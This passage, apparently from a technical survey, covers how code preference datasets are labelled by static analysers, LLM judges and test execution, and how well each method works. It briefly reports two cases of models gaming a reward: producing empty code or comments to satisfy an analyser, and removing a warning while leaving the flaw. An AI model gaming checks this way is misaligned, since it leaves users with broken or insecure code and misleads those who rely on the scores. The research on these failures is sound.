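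Analysers also disagree with each other. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving LLM-written code, cites a comparison in which Bandit flagged between 28% and 46% of a set of generated programs, while CodeQL flagged between 9% and 17% of the same programs. Switching tools would therefore produce different preference labels for the same code. This is a concern for any dataset labelled by an analyser, including the security portion of CodePrefBench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues.

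### Do code metrics match developers' ratings?

The obvious way to test an analyser's readability and maintainability scores is to compare them with developers' opinions. The evidence Kadam collected is mixed. Cognitive Complexity, a score that penalises nested code and jumps in its flow, did fairly well in an analysis of about 24,000 human ratings of 427 snippets. It correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how understandable they found it, but the results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly.

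The evidence for static metrics is weaker for LLM-written code. In a study of 787,562 pairs of human- and AI-written functions, complexity metrics added little information beyond code size. In another study, two standard metrics moved in opposite directions, so the conclusion about whether the code had become easier to maintain depended on the metric. Scores from readability models trained on human-written code had only a limited correlation with developers' ratings of AI-written Java.

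These findings support Weyssow and colleagues' complaint about static tools, but they don't show that an LLM judge does better. In one benchmark that Kadam cites, LLM judges' readability scores for Java had a correlation of 0.25 with human ratings, compared with 0.31 for an older static readability model. For Python, the LLM judges' correlation was 0.02.

### Instructions that a rule can check

Static analysis is most useful for checking instructions that are already precise rules. If a user asks for lines of at most 79 characters, a linter can check this exactly, and neither a human nor an LLM judge would do it better. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou et al., 2026), first circulated in October 2025 as *Vibe Checker*, uses this idea to test code LLMs.

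It is built on VeriCode, a list of 30 instructions, each with a program that returns pass or fail. Most of the instructions came from Ruff's rules. The researchers removed narrow and overlapping rules, along with those that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time with no loss of correctness. Ruff performs 27 of the 30 checks.

| Category | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding style | 9 | Keep every line within a set length |
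| Logic and code patterns | 9 | Use at most a set number of branches per function |
| Documentation | 6 | Write docstrings in a named format |
| Error handling | 4 | Use `OSError` instead of its older names |
| Libraries | 2 | Use Python's `pathlib` for work with files |

Many of the 30 instructions have an adjustable value, such as the line length, so they can produce hundreds of variants. SWE-IF adds them to 1,140 practical programming tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. For each task, a program shuffles the 30 instructions, then Claude 4 Opus goes through them in order and keeps those that are relevant to the task and compatible with the ones already chosen. It also sets the adjustable values, and a final check replaces any invalid ones with defaults. Each task ends up with five instructions and keeps its original unit tests. Two of the researchers inspected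 500 of the chosen instructions and found them all relevant and free of conflicts.

The 31 models received the instructions either all at once or one at a time as edits to an earlier answer. Adding them usually made the code less correct. Zhong and colleagues report the drop relative to the original score:

```
functional regression = (original pass@1 − new pass@1) / original pass@1
```

OpenAI's o4 mini solved 52.3% of the BigCodeBench tasks without extra instructions and about 47.3% with five, a relative regression of 9.6%. With all five instructions given at once, the average regression was 5.9% on BigCodeBench and 6.6% on LiveCodeBench. On BigCodeBench it rose to about 9% when the instructions were given one at a time, although the models followed more of them.

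Zhong and colleagues write that correctness fell for all models, but their detailed results include exceptions, such as Claude 4 Opus, which solved slightly more BigCodeBench tasks when it received all the instructions at once than when it received none. The tests themselves may also account for some of the average drop. Some tests replace Python's `open` function with a mock, and code that follows the instruction to use `pathlib` can bypass the mock and fail. This effect can't be large, since library instructions make up only about 2% of those added to BigCodeBench.

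Models followed most individual instructions but often missed at least one. On BigCodeBench, Claude 4 Opus followed 86% of the individual instructions but met all five on only 47% of the tasks, the best result when models received the instructions together. A model with an independent 86% chance of following each instruction would meet all five about as often. Instructions about documentation were the hardest, while the leading models followed nearly all of those about error handling.

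### Does following rules predict what people prefer?

Zhong and colleagues then compared their scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous models. Its coding section had more than 800,000 votes. They combined each model's instruction-following score with its correctness score:

```
combined score = α · instruction following + (1 − α) · correctness
```

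With weights from 0 to 1 tested, a mixture of the instruction-following and correctness scores always matched the LMArena ratings better than either score alone. On BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks, the best weight on instruction following was 40% for matching the ratings themselves and 70% for matching only the models' rank order. Instruction following alone predicted the rank order on these tasks better than correctness alone did, by more than 0.1 in correlation. On the contest problems, correctness was the better predictor.

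This is good evidence that tests miss something people care about, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the best α on the same models they used to measure the match, and the values they tried included using each score alone, so the best mixture could not do worse than either score. They do report that it beat both scores by a clear margin in every case. The comparison is also between whole models, and only about 30 of them. A model that formats docstrings correctly may also be better at many other things, so the correlation doesn't show that people would prefer a particular response because it obeyed the rules. The LMArena voters also weren't judging responses to the VeriCode instructions.

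The method also works only for instructions that a rule can express. These include some requests that SWE-Gate discarded because tests couldn't check them, such as those about formatting and documentation. No rule expresses "Make this easy for a beginner." A developer could replace it with a limit on branches, but a model could meet that limit with the dense one-line version of `shipping`. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers can't assess API design, maintainability or elegance, and suggest using LLM judges for these.

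### Training on analyser feedback

An analyser can score any number of programs at almost no cost, which makes it attractive as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues tested this with a method called REAL, applied to three small models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family. The reward for each program combines an analyser's verdict with its test results:

```
reward = α · quality + (1 − α) · share of unit tests passed
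```

Quality is 1 if the analyser finds nothing wrong and 0 otherwise. Code that doesn't run gets a reward of −1. The analyser is either MyPy or a set of security detectors that the researchers built, depending on the task.

In early experiments with the quality reward alone, the model learned to produce empty code or comments, which give an analyser nothing to report. In later comparisons, the smallest model trained on the quality reward alone got a clean result from MyPy on 99.8% of a set of algorithm problems, but it solved only 4.4% of the set, down from 19.7% before training.

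The combined reward worked much better. These are the results for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, on 164 security-related tasks:

| Reward used in training | Passes tests | No security warnings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| Tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| Analyser only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| Tests and analyser | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |

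Training on tests alone can also make security worse. On a separate set of database tasks, it reduced the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that triggered no warnings from 88% to 6%. The reward did not penalize SQL injection, and queries built unsafely still pass ordinary tests.

However, the detectors that supplied the reward also produced the final security scores. Although the tasks were new to the model, the detectors still had the same blind spots, so the scores don't show whether the code was safer or merely avoided the patterns the detectors flag. Yao and colleagues also found analyser rewards better than rewards from security tests, but that comparison has the same problem because the detectors judged both. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a similar design, in which code that passes its tests earns a lower reward if Bandit reports serious problems.

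Lunghi and colleagues used an LLM judge as a separate measure of security, although they gave warnings to models during generation and didn't train the models. In their method, Steering, a program runs Semgrep after each new line. If Semgrep reports a problem, the program deletes the code from that line onwards, adds the warning to the prompt and lets the model continue. The researchers tested four ways of using warnings on each of three models. On RiskyPy, all 12 combinations significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings, by 12 to 48 percentage points. By the judge's ratings, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only two of the 12, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. For that model, Steering's gain, for instance, was 47 points by the analysers' measure and 12 by the judge's.

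The judge is imperfect too. Two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33, and the judge's labels matched each expert's slightly more often. Even so, a difference this large suggests that analyser scores greatly exaggerate the benefit of analyser feedback. Some of the benefit may be possible without an analyser. Asking DeepSeek to criticise and revise its own code raised its share of working, secure programs from 52.5% to 63.5%, almost as much as Steering did, though it required generating about ten times as much text.

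Models sometimes removed a warning but left the program insecure. On RiskyPy, this happened in 9% to 12% of the cases where a rule had interrupted the model. The model had not necessarily disguised the flaw, because the program may have contained an unrelated one. The two Qwen2.5 models more often broke the program. They could sometimes swap a library for a safer one but struggled when a fix meant restructuring the code, such as removing a call to `eval`, which runs text as code.

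Kadam compared several techniques with a simple alternative using the same amount of compute, in which the model writes several programs and a ranking formula based partly on analyser warnings picks one. Fine-tuning and repeated revision in response to warnings beat this alternative only on the number of warnings. An LLM judge rated the repeatedly revised code lower on all four models tested. The simple alternative matched or beat prompting, planning and self-revision in most comparisons, even on measures that the ranking formula didn't use. Analyser warnings may therefore be more useful for choosing among finished programs than as a target for the model to optimise.

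## How is a preference dataset built from an AI judge's ratings?

To build a preference dataset from an LLM judge's ratings, a developer collects several responses to each instruction, has the judge rate them and turns the ratings into preference pairs. Unlike a static analyser, the judge can take the user's instruction into account. The best-known example for code is CodeUltraFeedback, which Weyssow and colleagues released in March 2024. Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues published the journal version in 2026.

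The design comes from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general conversations. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the scores more consistent, Cui and colleagues described what each score meant for each quality, showed GPT-4 all four answers at once and required it to explain every score. In a separate step, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer with advice on improving it.

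### From an instruction to four answers

To limit their OpenAI bill, Weyssow and colleagues used only 10,000 random instructions from Magicoder Evol-Instruct, a public collection in which a language model had rewritten simple programming requests into harder ones. They divided the instructions into five groups of 2,000 and assigned each group one preference: instruction following, explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, or style.

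Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 14, answered each instruction. Two of the 14 were OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The other 12 had public weights and ranged from about 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, including versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, WizardCoder and Mistral.

Each model received the instruction with a "principle" added, a sentence or two telling it to pursue the assigned preference. Each principle was chosen at random from ten that ChatGPT had written for that preference. Weyssow and colleagues wanted ten so that the answers would vary. But all ten readability principles ask for clear, brief comments and documentation in slightly different words, so most of the variety probably comes from the models.

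### From four answers to a preference pair

GPT-3.5-Turbo then rated the four answers together, using a rubric for the assigned preference. The readability rubric covers four points: whether the code and its comments are clear, whether the comments are brief but informative, whether they help to explain the code, and whether people with different technical backgrounds could follow it. It also describes each rating, roughly as follows:

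| Rating | Readability of the answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | Outstanding, with clear, brief and thorough comments that open the code to everyone |
| 4 | Clear and concise, with logic and purpose that are easy to understand |
| 3 | Reasonably clear, with helpful comments but room for improvement |
| 2 | Few comments, which give little insight |
| 1 | Hard to follow, with few or no helpful comments |

One of the readability instructions is to write a Python algorithm that uses ternary search and illustrate what each critical stage does. Ternary search finds an item in a sorted list by dividing the list into three parts, working out which part must contain the item, and repeating this on that part. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave GPT-4's answer a 5, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's a 4, Mistral-7B's a 3 and CodeLlama-13B's a 2.

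According to the judge, GPT-4's comments explained every stage and compared ternary search with binary search, the more common method, which halves the list. The judge described CodeLlama's code as clear but its comments as minimal, and criticized them for not discussing how ternary search relates to other search strategies.

To make a preference pair, Weyssow and colleagues use the highest-rated answer as the chosen response and the lowest-rated as the rejected response. In this example, GPT-4's answer is chosen and CodeLlama's is rejected. The pair does not include the other two answers, the judge's ratings or its reasons for them.

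This pair is reasonable, since the user wanted the stages explained. But the judge found both programs clear, so the difference between them is the amount of commentary, and the instruction would have fitted the explanation preference at least as well. The user hadn't asked for a comparison with binary search. The judge didn't mention in either reason whether the program finds the item. Under the same rubric, the plain loop that solves the duplicate-removal example might need comments to score well, even if a beginner could follow it without them.

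### What the ratings look like

The average rating across the dataset was 3.98 for GPT-4-Turbo's answers, 3.69 for GPT-3.5-Turbo's and 3.39 for WizardCoder-33B's. WizardLM-7B's answers had the lowest average, 2.62. The top-rated answers tended to be slightly longer than the bottom-rated ones.

GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore judging its own answers, and it placed them second among the 14 models. It rated GPT-4-Turbo's answer above its own 51.6% of the time when both had answered the same instruction. In the first version of the paper, Weyssow and colleagues took this as a sign of impartiality. It does show that the judge could recognise a stronger model, but the judge could still have given itself an unearned lead over the other 12 models. Detecting such a lead would require a second judge or people to rate the same answers.

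Weyssow and colleagues also report that a model other than these two wrote the preferred answer for 73% of the instructions. They see this as protection against a tuned model learning to imitate a single source. However, much of the 73% follows from the way they drew the models. The chance that a random four out of 14 includes neither OpenAI model is

```
C(12, 4) / C(14, 4) = 495 / 1001 ≈ 0.49
```

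Neither OpenAI model answered about 49% of the instructions, so another model had to win those. The two OpenAI models won 27% of all instructions, or a little over half of those that at least one of them answered. If all 14 models had been equally good, the two would have won about 14%. The preferred answers come from many models, but they lean towards OpenAI's more than the 73% won by other models suggests.

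### One preference per instruction

Assigning a single preference to each instruction makes clear what each label refers to, and the judge makes only one set of ratings per instruction instead of five. However, the ratings don't show how an answer does on the other four preferences. An answer with a 5 for readability may be slow or may ignore part of the request. UltraFeedback, by contrast, has scores for all four of its qualities on every answer, so a developer can average them or look for conflicts.

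Training also mixes the five kinds of pair. Unless the developer adds the assigned preference to the instruction, the model gets no indication that one pair was judged on commentary and another on speed.

The principles have a similar effect. All four models were told to write readable code, so a readability pair compares a better attempt with a worse one, and no pair includes code written without that principle. Users don't usually ask for readable code. If a developer trains on the original instruction alone, the model learns to write heavily commented code without being asked, which suits a learner better than someone who wants three lines to paste into a project.

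Randomly assigning principles lets researchers measure how a principle affects a model's writing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) uses the principles recorded in UltraFeedback to test whether an instruction to be honest makes models write "rather than" more often.

### Rating code without running it

Because the judge doesn't run the code, it can rate explanations, unfinished fragments and programs that depend on missing software, but it can also prefer a program that doesn't work. Weyssow and colleagues later had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate solutions to HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, for correctness and usefulness. GPT-4 gave clearly higher ratings to solutions that passed the tests. GPT-3.5, which labeled the dataset, rated passing and failing solutions almost the same. Some of the chosen responses in CodeUltraFeedback are therefore probably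 wrong, and the ratings don't reliably identify them.

Having an AI judge rate code without running it hurts the efficiency ratings most, because the judge has to estimate from the text whether a program saves time and memory, although a computer could measure both. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) instead counts the processor instructions that each solution uses. It labels conciseness by length alone.

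The written reasons may also have improved the ratings less than Weyssow and colleagues hoped. They expected that asking for a reason would make the judge think before scoring, but in the ternary-search example the rating comes before the reason. If GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote them in that order, the reason couldn't have influenced the rating, because a language model writes from beginning to end. For their benchmark, the researchers put the reason first.

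Some evidence supports rating the answers together. Cui and colleagues trained two versions of a reward model, one on the four detailed scores and the other on a single overall score that GPT-4 had given each answer separately. Averaged over four datasets, the version trained on detailed scores matched human choices in 71.0% of cases, compared with 69.9% for the version trained on overall scores. The small gain could come from comparing the answers side by side or from splitting quality into four parts, since the two versions differed in both.

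### Ties and the discarded middle

When four answers are rated on a five-point scale, some will often tie. If several share the highest or lowest rating, Weyssow and colleagues pick one of them at random. This is harmless if the ratings are, say, 4, 4, 3 and 2, because either of the top answers beats the bottom one by two points. But if all four answers have the same rating, the "chosen" and "rejected" labels are random, so the instruction needs to be dropped to avoid adding noise to the training data.

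Pairing the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one gives the widest gap in ratings, so a small error in either rating is less likely to reverse the label. But four answers can form six pairs, and this method keeps only one. After setting aside 500 instructions for the benchmark, Weyssow and colleagues trained on 9,500 of a possible 57,000 pairs. UltraFeedback yields 340,025 pairs, or 89% of all possible comparisons among its answers.

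The discarded comparisons include the close ones, such as a DeepSeek-Coder response rated 4 against a Mistral response rated 3. Their labels are less certain, but a strong model may learn more from the finer differences in these pairs than from the contrast between GPT-4 and CodeLlama-13B.

The choice of answering models may matter less than one would expect. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares training on 10,000-sample portions of UltraFeedback with answers from strong, middling and weak models. The average scores over six kinds of benchmark were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. The source of the instructions made more difference. On coding benchmarks, instructions from Evol-Instruct, the rewriting method that produced CodeUltraFeedback's source instructions, raised the score from 45.1 to 47.5, while instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats, lowered it to 43.9.

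### How well did the judge agree with people?

To check the judge, two of the paper's authors rated 20 answers for each of the five preferences. They and the LLM judges all used a scale from 1 to 10. Weyssow and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

```
κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

Here p_o is the share of answers on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of ratings but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

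| Preference | GPT-3.5 and first author | GPT-3.5 and second author | The two authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Explanation | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Complexity and efficiency | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Readability | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Style | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

GPT-3.5's ratings for explanation, readability and style agreed with each author's more than the authors' ratings agreed with each other. Its agreement with the authors was much weaker on instruction following. This matters because a fifth of the dataset covers instruction following, and Weyssow and colleagues had criticised static tools for missing the nuances of instructions.

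These figures count two ratings as a match if they are no more than two points apart, so a 7 agrees with a 9. The effect is easier to see if one writes kappa in terms of disagreement:

```
κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)
```

Raters with similar views often differ by a point or two but seldom by more, while random ratings are more often far apart. Counting ratings within two points of each other as agreement therefore removes a larger proportion of the observed disagreements than of those expected by chance, which raises kappa.

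Suppose that two raters give different ratings to 60% of the answers, compared with 80% by chance. Their kappa is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25. If ratings within two points of each other count as agreement, the same ratings might disagree on only 15% of the answers, compared with 35% by chance. Kappa would then be 1 − 15/35, or 0.57. The increase can be far greater if the calculation applies this tolerance to the observed agreement but not to the chance agreement. Two raters who chose 8, 9 or 10 at random would then have a kappa of 1, because their ratings would never differ by more than two points.

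A two-point difference on a ten-point scale is roughly a one-point difference on the dataset's five-point scale, which is enough to decide a preference pair. The check therefore allows disagreements that could reverse a label.

The check also had the judge rate one answer at a time, with a reference answer, whereas for the dataset it rated four models' answers together without one. All 100 answers in the check came from one model, a version of CodeLlama-7B that Weyssow and colleagues had tuned on CodeUltraFeedback. The check gives some reason to trust GPT-3.5's readability ratings, at least by the standards of two of the dataset's creators, but it doesn't show how often a programmer would prefer the response that the dataset marks as chosen.

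Cui and colleagues came closer to testing that by having three students compare 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, and choose a winner or declare a tie. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with their majority vote 68.6% of the time.

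The result was less favourable for reasoning tasks, which included coding, mathematics and logic. GPT-4 declared fewer ties than the students did, and more losses for the model under test. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the outcome closely matched the students' votes rather than GPT-4's.

### What later datasets changed

Later projects kept written criteria and numerical ratings but changed nearly everything else. One change was to add tests. In *Beyond Correct Patches*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of feedback on faulty C++ programs, in which each response contains an explanation and a repaired program. They expanded beginners' solutions to three exercises into 534 programs by renaming variables and making similar alterations. Three models then responded to each program under three prompts.

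A response was labeled accepted only if its repaired program passed every test and GPT-4 gave the response an average of at least 4.0 out of 5 over seven criteria, such as conciseness and ease of understanding. All other valid responses were labeled rejected. This produced 6,284 pairs. The test requirement keeps code that doesn't work out of the accepted responses, but a rejected response may have a bad repair, a bad explanation or both, and the label doesn't record which.

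Fang and colleagues also wrote separate rubrics for beginners and experienced developers. The beginner rubric favours plain language and step-by-step guidance, while the other favours brief prose, exact references to the code and a note on trade-offs. With a single readability rubric, as in CodeUltraFeedback, an answer that suits one group may lose points for not suiting the other.

*OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek et al., 2025) used tests and ratings on a much larger scale. Its 5 million Python questions each have one solution, so the dataset supplies examples for SFT instead of preference pairs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote the solutions and ten tests for each, then rated how well the solutions met the requirements, followed sound logic and handled unusual inputs. The model tended to rate its own work highly, which Ahmad and colleagues attribute to a bias towards consistency with itself.

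Even so, the ratings were useful for choosing training data. Ahmad and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 500,000 samples chosen in different ways:

| Samples used for training | HumanEval | MBPP (another set of Python problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.9% | 81.0% |
| Failed all the tests | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| Passed all the tests | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| Top rating from the judge | 84.8% | 82.3% |

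The top-rated samples passed only 77.4% of the tests, yet they gave the best results. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that filtering by tests removes unusual questions whose correct solutions fail a faulty test or are hard to run. The advantage is small, about three of HumanEval's 164 problems. HumanEval tests correctness, so the result doesn't show that the ratings capture readability or style.

Other projects tried to remove doubtful pairs. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes a judge that gives each issue raised in an AI-written code review a score from 0 to 10. Two issues of the same type form a pair only if their scores differ by more than a set threshold, which rules out ties. The method produced 8,400 pairs from 5,000 code changes. For part of their collection, Paul and colleagues instead required several leading models to agree on the strength of a preference, to reduce the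 influence of any one judge's tendencies.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, showed why such filters might be necessary. They scored the pairs in five public datasets with a separate reward model. In UltraFeedback and three other general datasets, the model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The labels on the other 20–30% are at least uncertain, but they aren't necessarily wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too.

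The reward model agreed more often with the labels in Code-Preference-Pairs, the only dataset devoted to code. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that missing features and syntax errors make the better response easier to spot. But the score gaps were small when the two programs did the same thing and the chosen one only had more commentary. In the ternary-search example, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave scores three points apart for a similar difference.

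Filtering can also remove too much. Djuhera and colleagues kept only examples with well-written instructions and highly scored responses, and only when the reward model agreed with how the responses were ranked. A Llama model trained on these examples solved 65.6% of HumanEval, compared with 67.2% when trained on the best original dataset. The score reached 69.1% after they loosened the limits and added back more code, mathematics and instruction-following examples.

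The best original dataset in that comparison came from *Tulu 3* (2024), which updated the UltraFeedback recipe with GPT-4o as the judge. For some instructions, one of the four answers came from the model the researchers were about to train, so the pairs can include that model's own typical mistakes. CodeUltraFeedback's pool includes CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, the model that Weyssow and colleagues later tuned. But each instruction went to four of the 14 models, chosen at random, so CodeLlama-7B-Instruct would have answered only about 29% of the instructions, and most pairs contrast other models' programs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) replaces fixed pairing rules, such as best against worst, with active learning, in which an algorithm decides which answers are worth comparing.

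The rubric can also vary from one instruction to the next. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a language model is given answers already ranked by preference and writes criteria that would explain the ranking. The same model then judges the answers by those criteria, and the researchers keep the criteria only if the verdict matches the original label. For the ternary-search request, such a rubric might include "explains each stage of the search", which the general readability rubric leaves out. But the method needs reliable preferences to begin with, because criteria that reproduce a mistaken label would also pass the check.

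## How are preference pairs built by running code?

An LLM judge that only reads code can rank a broken program above a working one, so some developers label pairs by running the programs on tests instead.

Miao and colleagues used the simplest version of this method. They collected problems and tests from programming contest sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, and had a code LLM write eight programs per problem. They then ran the programs on the tests and randomly paired one that passed with one that failed, which gave them about 3,000 pairs.

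A problem yields a pair only if its eight programs include at least one pass and one failure. If the model solves the problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance of this is

```
1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8
```

A preference pair needs one program that passes the tests and one that fails. If a model independently samples eight programs for a problem, the chance of getting at least one of each is 99% for a problem it solves half the time, 34% for one it solves 95% of the time and 15% for one it solves 2% of the time. Most pairs therefore come from problems that are moderately difficult for that model.

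The results of training also depend on which model writes the programs. Miao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on pairs of its own programs, and its score on MBPP rose from 74.3% to 76.5%. When they trained it on another model's programs instead, the score fell to 73.5%. The differences are small, but they suggest that a model learns more from its own programs than from another model's.

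### Tests from a stronger model

Few public problems come with good tests, which kept Miao and colleagues' dataset small. To use instructions that came without tests, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *PLUM*, had GPT-4 write a short analysis, a reference solution and a set of tests for each instruction. They kept the tests only if the reference solution passed them. The share kept was 64% for OSS-Instruct, a collection of tasks that a language model based on real code, but only 42% for Evol-Instruct and 46% for ShareGPT.

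The model being trained then wrote 20 programs per instruction, or 50 for Evol-Instruct. A program counted as good if it passed every test and bad if it failed any. Zhang, Diao and colleagues removed programs that didn't run at all, because using them as bad examples didn't reliably help. They trained with both DPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which doesn't need pairs because it learns from single responses marked good or bad.

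### Programs and tests that score each other

In *CodeDPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, to write 15 programs and 15 tests for each task, with no reference solution. Since any program or test might be wrong, they scored both, raising a program's score when it passed high-scoring tests and a test's score when high-scoring programs passed it. The idea comes from PageRank, the algorithm that ranks a web page by the rank of the pages that link to it. They then used the results to train smaller models.

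Every program and test starts with a score of 1. In each round, the scores change as follows:

```
program score = (1 − d) · old score + d · (sum of scores of the tests it passes)
test score    = (1 − d) · old score + d · (sum of scores of the programs that pass it)
```

The constant d sets how quickly the scores change. Zhang, Li and colleagues used d = 0.85 and ten rounds for the dataset, but their worked example uses d = 0.5 and two rounds. In the example, program 1 passes tests 1 and 2, program 2 passes only test 1, and program 3 passes only test 3.

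Their code updates the test scores first, then uses them to update the program scores. In the first round, test 1's score rises to 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (1 + 1) = 1.5 because two programs pass it, while the other tests' scores stay at 1. Program 1's score then rises to 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (1.5 + 1) = 1.75.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Test 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.375 |
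| Test 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Program 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.6875 |
| Program 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Program 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Program 1 becomes the chosen response and program 3 the rejected one. Programs 2 and 3 each pass one test, so counting passed tests would leave them tied, but program 2 scores higher because the test it passes has more support. The formula printed in the paper uses the previous round's scores for both updates. It gives program 1 scores of 1.5 and then 2, but the final order is the same.

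On HumanEval, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared the mutual scores with the programs' results on the benchmark's own tests. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a count of passed tests and 0.61 for a rule that accepts only programs that pass every generated test. Training on pairs from the mutual scores raised DeepSeekCoder-1.3B's HumanEval score from 31.5% to 42.1%. Pairs from the simple count raised it to 37.2%, and random pairs lowered it to 21.3%.

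### Limiting the harm from bad tests

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, relied entirely on the model in training, which wrote its own programs and tests. They used two devices to limit the harm from bad tests. The first is a selection rule that pairs each program with a test:

1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests.
2. The chosen test is the hardest one that this program passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass.
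3. The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails.
4. The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests, among those that fail the rejected test.

The second technique appends each test to its program, after a sentence saying that the code should satisfy the test. The program then passes its test in the chosen response and fails it in the rejected one. Because the researchers ran the code, this difference is certain even if the program or the test is wrong.

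To check the pairs, Liu, Zhang and colleagues had the much larger DeepSeek-Coder-V2 write new tests. The chosen program passed in 51.9% of pairs, the rejected program in 16.7%, and the chosen program alone in 36.9%. Both programs therefore passed in about 15% of pairs. By this measure, only about 2% of pairs were reversed, meaning that only the rejected program passed. A far more common problem was that both programs failed, which happened in about 46% of pairs. The new tests also came from a language model, so they may have missed some reversals.

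Using the selection rule in training clearly improved HumanEval results. The benefit of appending the tests is less certain, since leaving them out slightly raised three of the eight benchmark scores and lowered four.

| Method | Test writer | Dataset size | Example of HumanEval gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLUM | GPT-4 | Up to about 120,000 programs before filtering, for at most 1,500 instructions | 76.8% to 80.5% (MagiCoder-S-DS, with KTO) |
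| CodeDPO | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 93,000 correctness pairs and 21,000 speed pairs | 73.2% to 83.5% (MagiCoder-S-DS) |
| DSTC | The model in training | At most one pair for each of about 50,000 instructions | 72.0% to 74.4% (StarCoder2-15B-Instruct, with DPO) |

These gains are mainly of historical interest because the models are small and old. They also aren't directly comparable. For example, the PLUM and CodeDPO papers report different starting scores for the same model.

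### When wrong programs and wrong tests agree

All of these methods treat agreement between programs and tests as evidence that both are right. But a model that misunderstands an instruction can make the same mistake in both. Suppose the instruction is to count the numbers in a list that are at most n:

```python
def program_1(xs, n):
    return sum(x < n for x in xs)

def program_2(xs, n):
    return sum(x < n for x in xs) or None

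def program_3(xs, n):
    return sum(x <= n for x in xs)

# Each test calls one of the programs as "count"
# Test 1: count([1, 2, 3], 3) == 2
# Test 2: count([5, 5], 5) == 0
# Test 3: count([4, 7], 4) == 1
```

Only program 3 and test 3 are correct. Programs 1 and 2 leave out numbers equal to n, and program 2 also returns `None` instead of zero. Tests 1 and 2 contain the same misreading, since the right answers are 3 and 2.

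The passes and failures are the same as in the CodeDPO example. Program 1 therefore gets the highest score and program 3 the lowest, so the preference pair rejects the only correct program. More rounds would widen the gap. DSTC's rule would also choose program 1, with test 2, and reject program 3, with test 1. A rule that requires a program to pass every test would produce no pair. But if the model hadn't written test 3, that rule would choose program 1 as well.

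Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, studied the same misreading. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to read "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote tasks and programs, and the researchers trained it on those of its own answers that matched an answer key. The labels come from running code in a similar way, though this isn't preference training.

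When the answer key came from running the model's own programs, the key contained the misreading on all 431 tasks the researchers could check in one round. After three rounds of training, the model gave the correct answer at most 3% of the time. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the design nearly guarantees this result, because the programs already contained the misreading.

Writing the solution before the tests may add to the problem. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that when a prompt contains wrong code, the tests a model writes are more likely to accept that code. PLUM and DSTC have the model write a solution before the tests, so an error in the solution can carry over into the tests. CodeDPO has the model write tests from the instruction alone, which avoids this, but the model can still misread the instruction when writing both the code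 and the tests.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) found that a model's programs scored up to 40% higher on the model's own tests than on the real tests. When the model wrote only the inputs and the expected outputs came from correct solutions, its programs scored at most 5% higher. This suggests that wrong expected outputs inflate scores more than poorly chosen inputs do. The models' own tests still caught some errors. But *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that repairing programs against the models' own tests lowered several models' HumanEval scores, while repairing them against the benchmark's tests raised scores.

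### How well do the remedies work?

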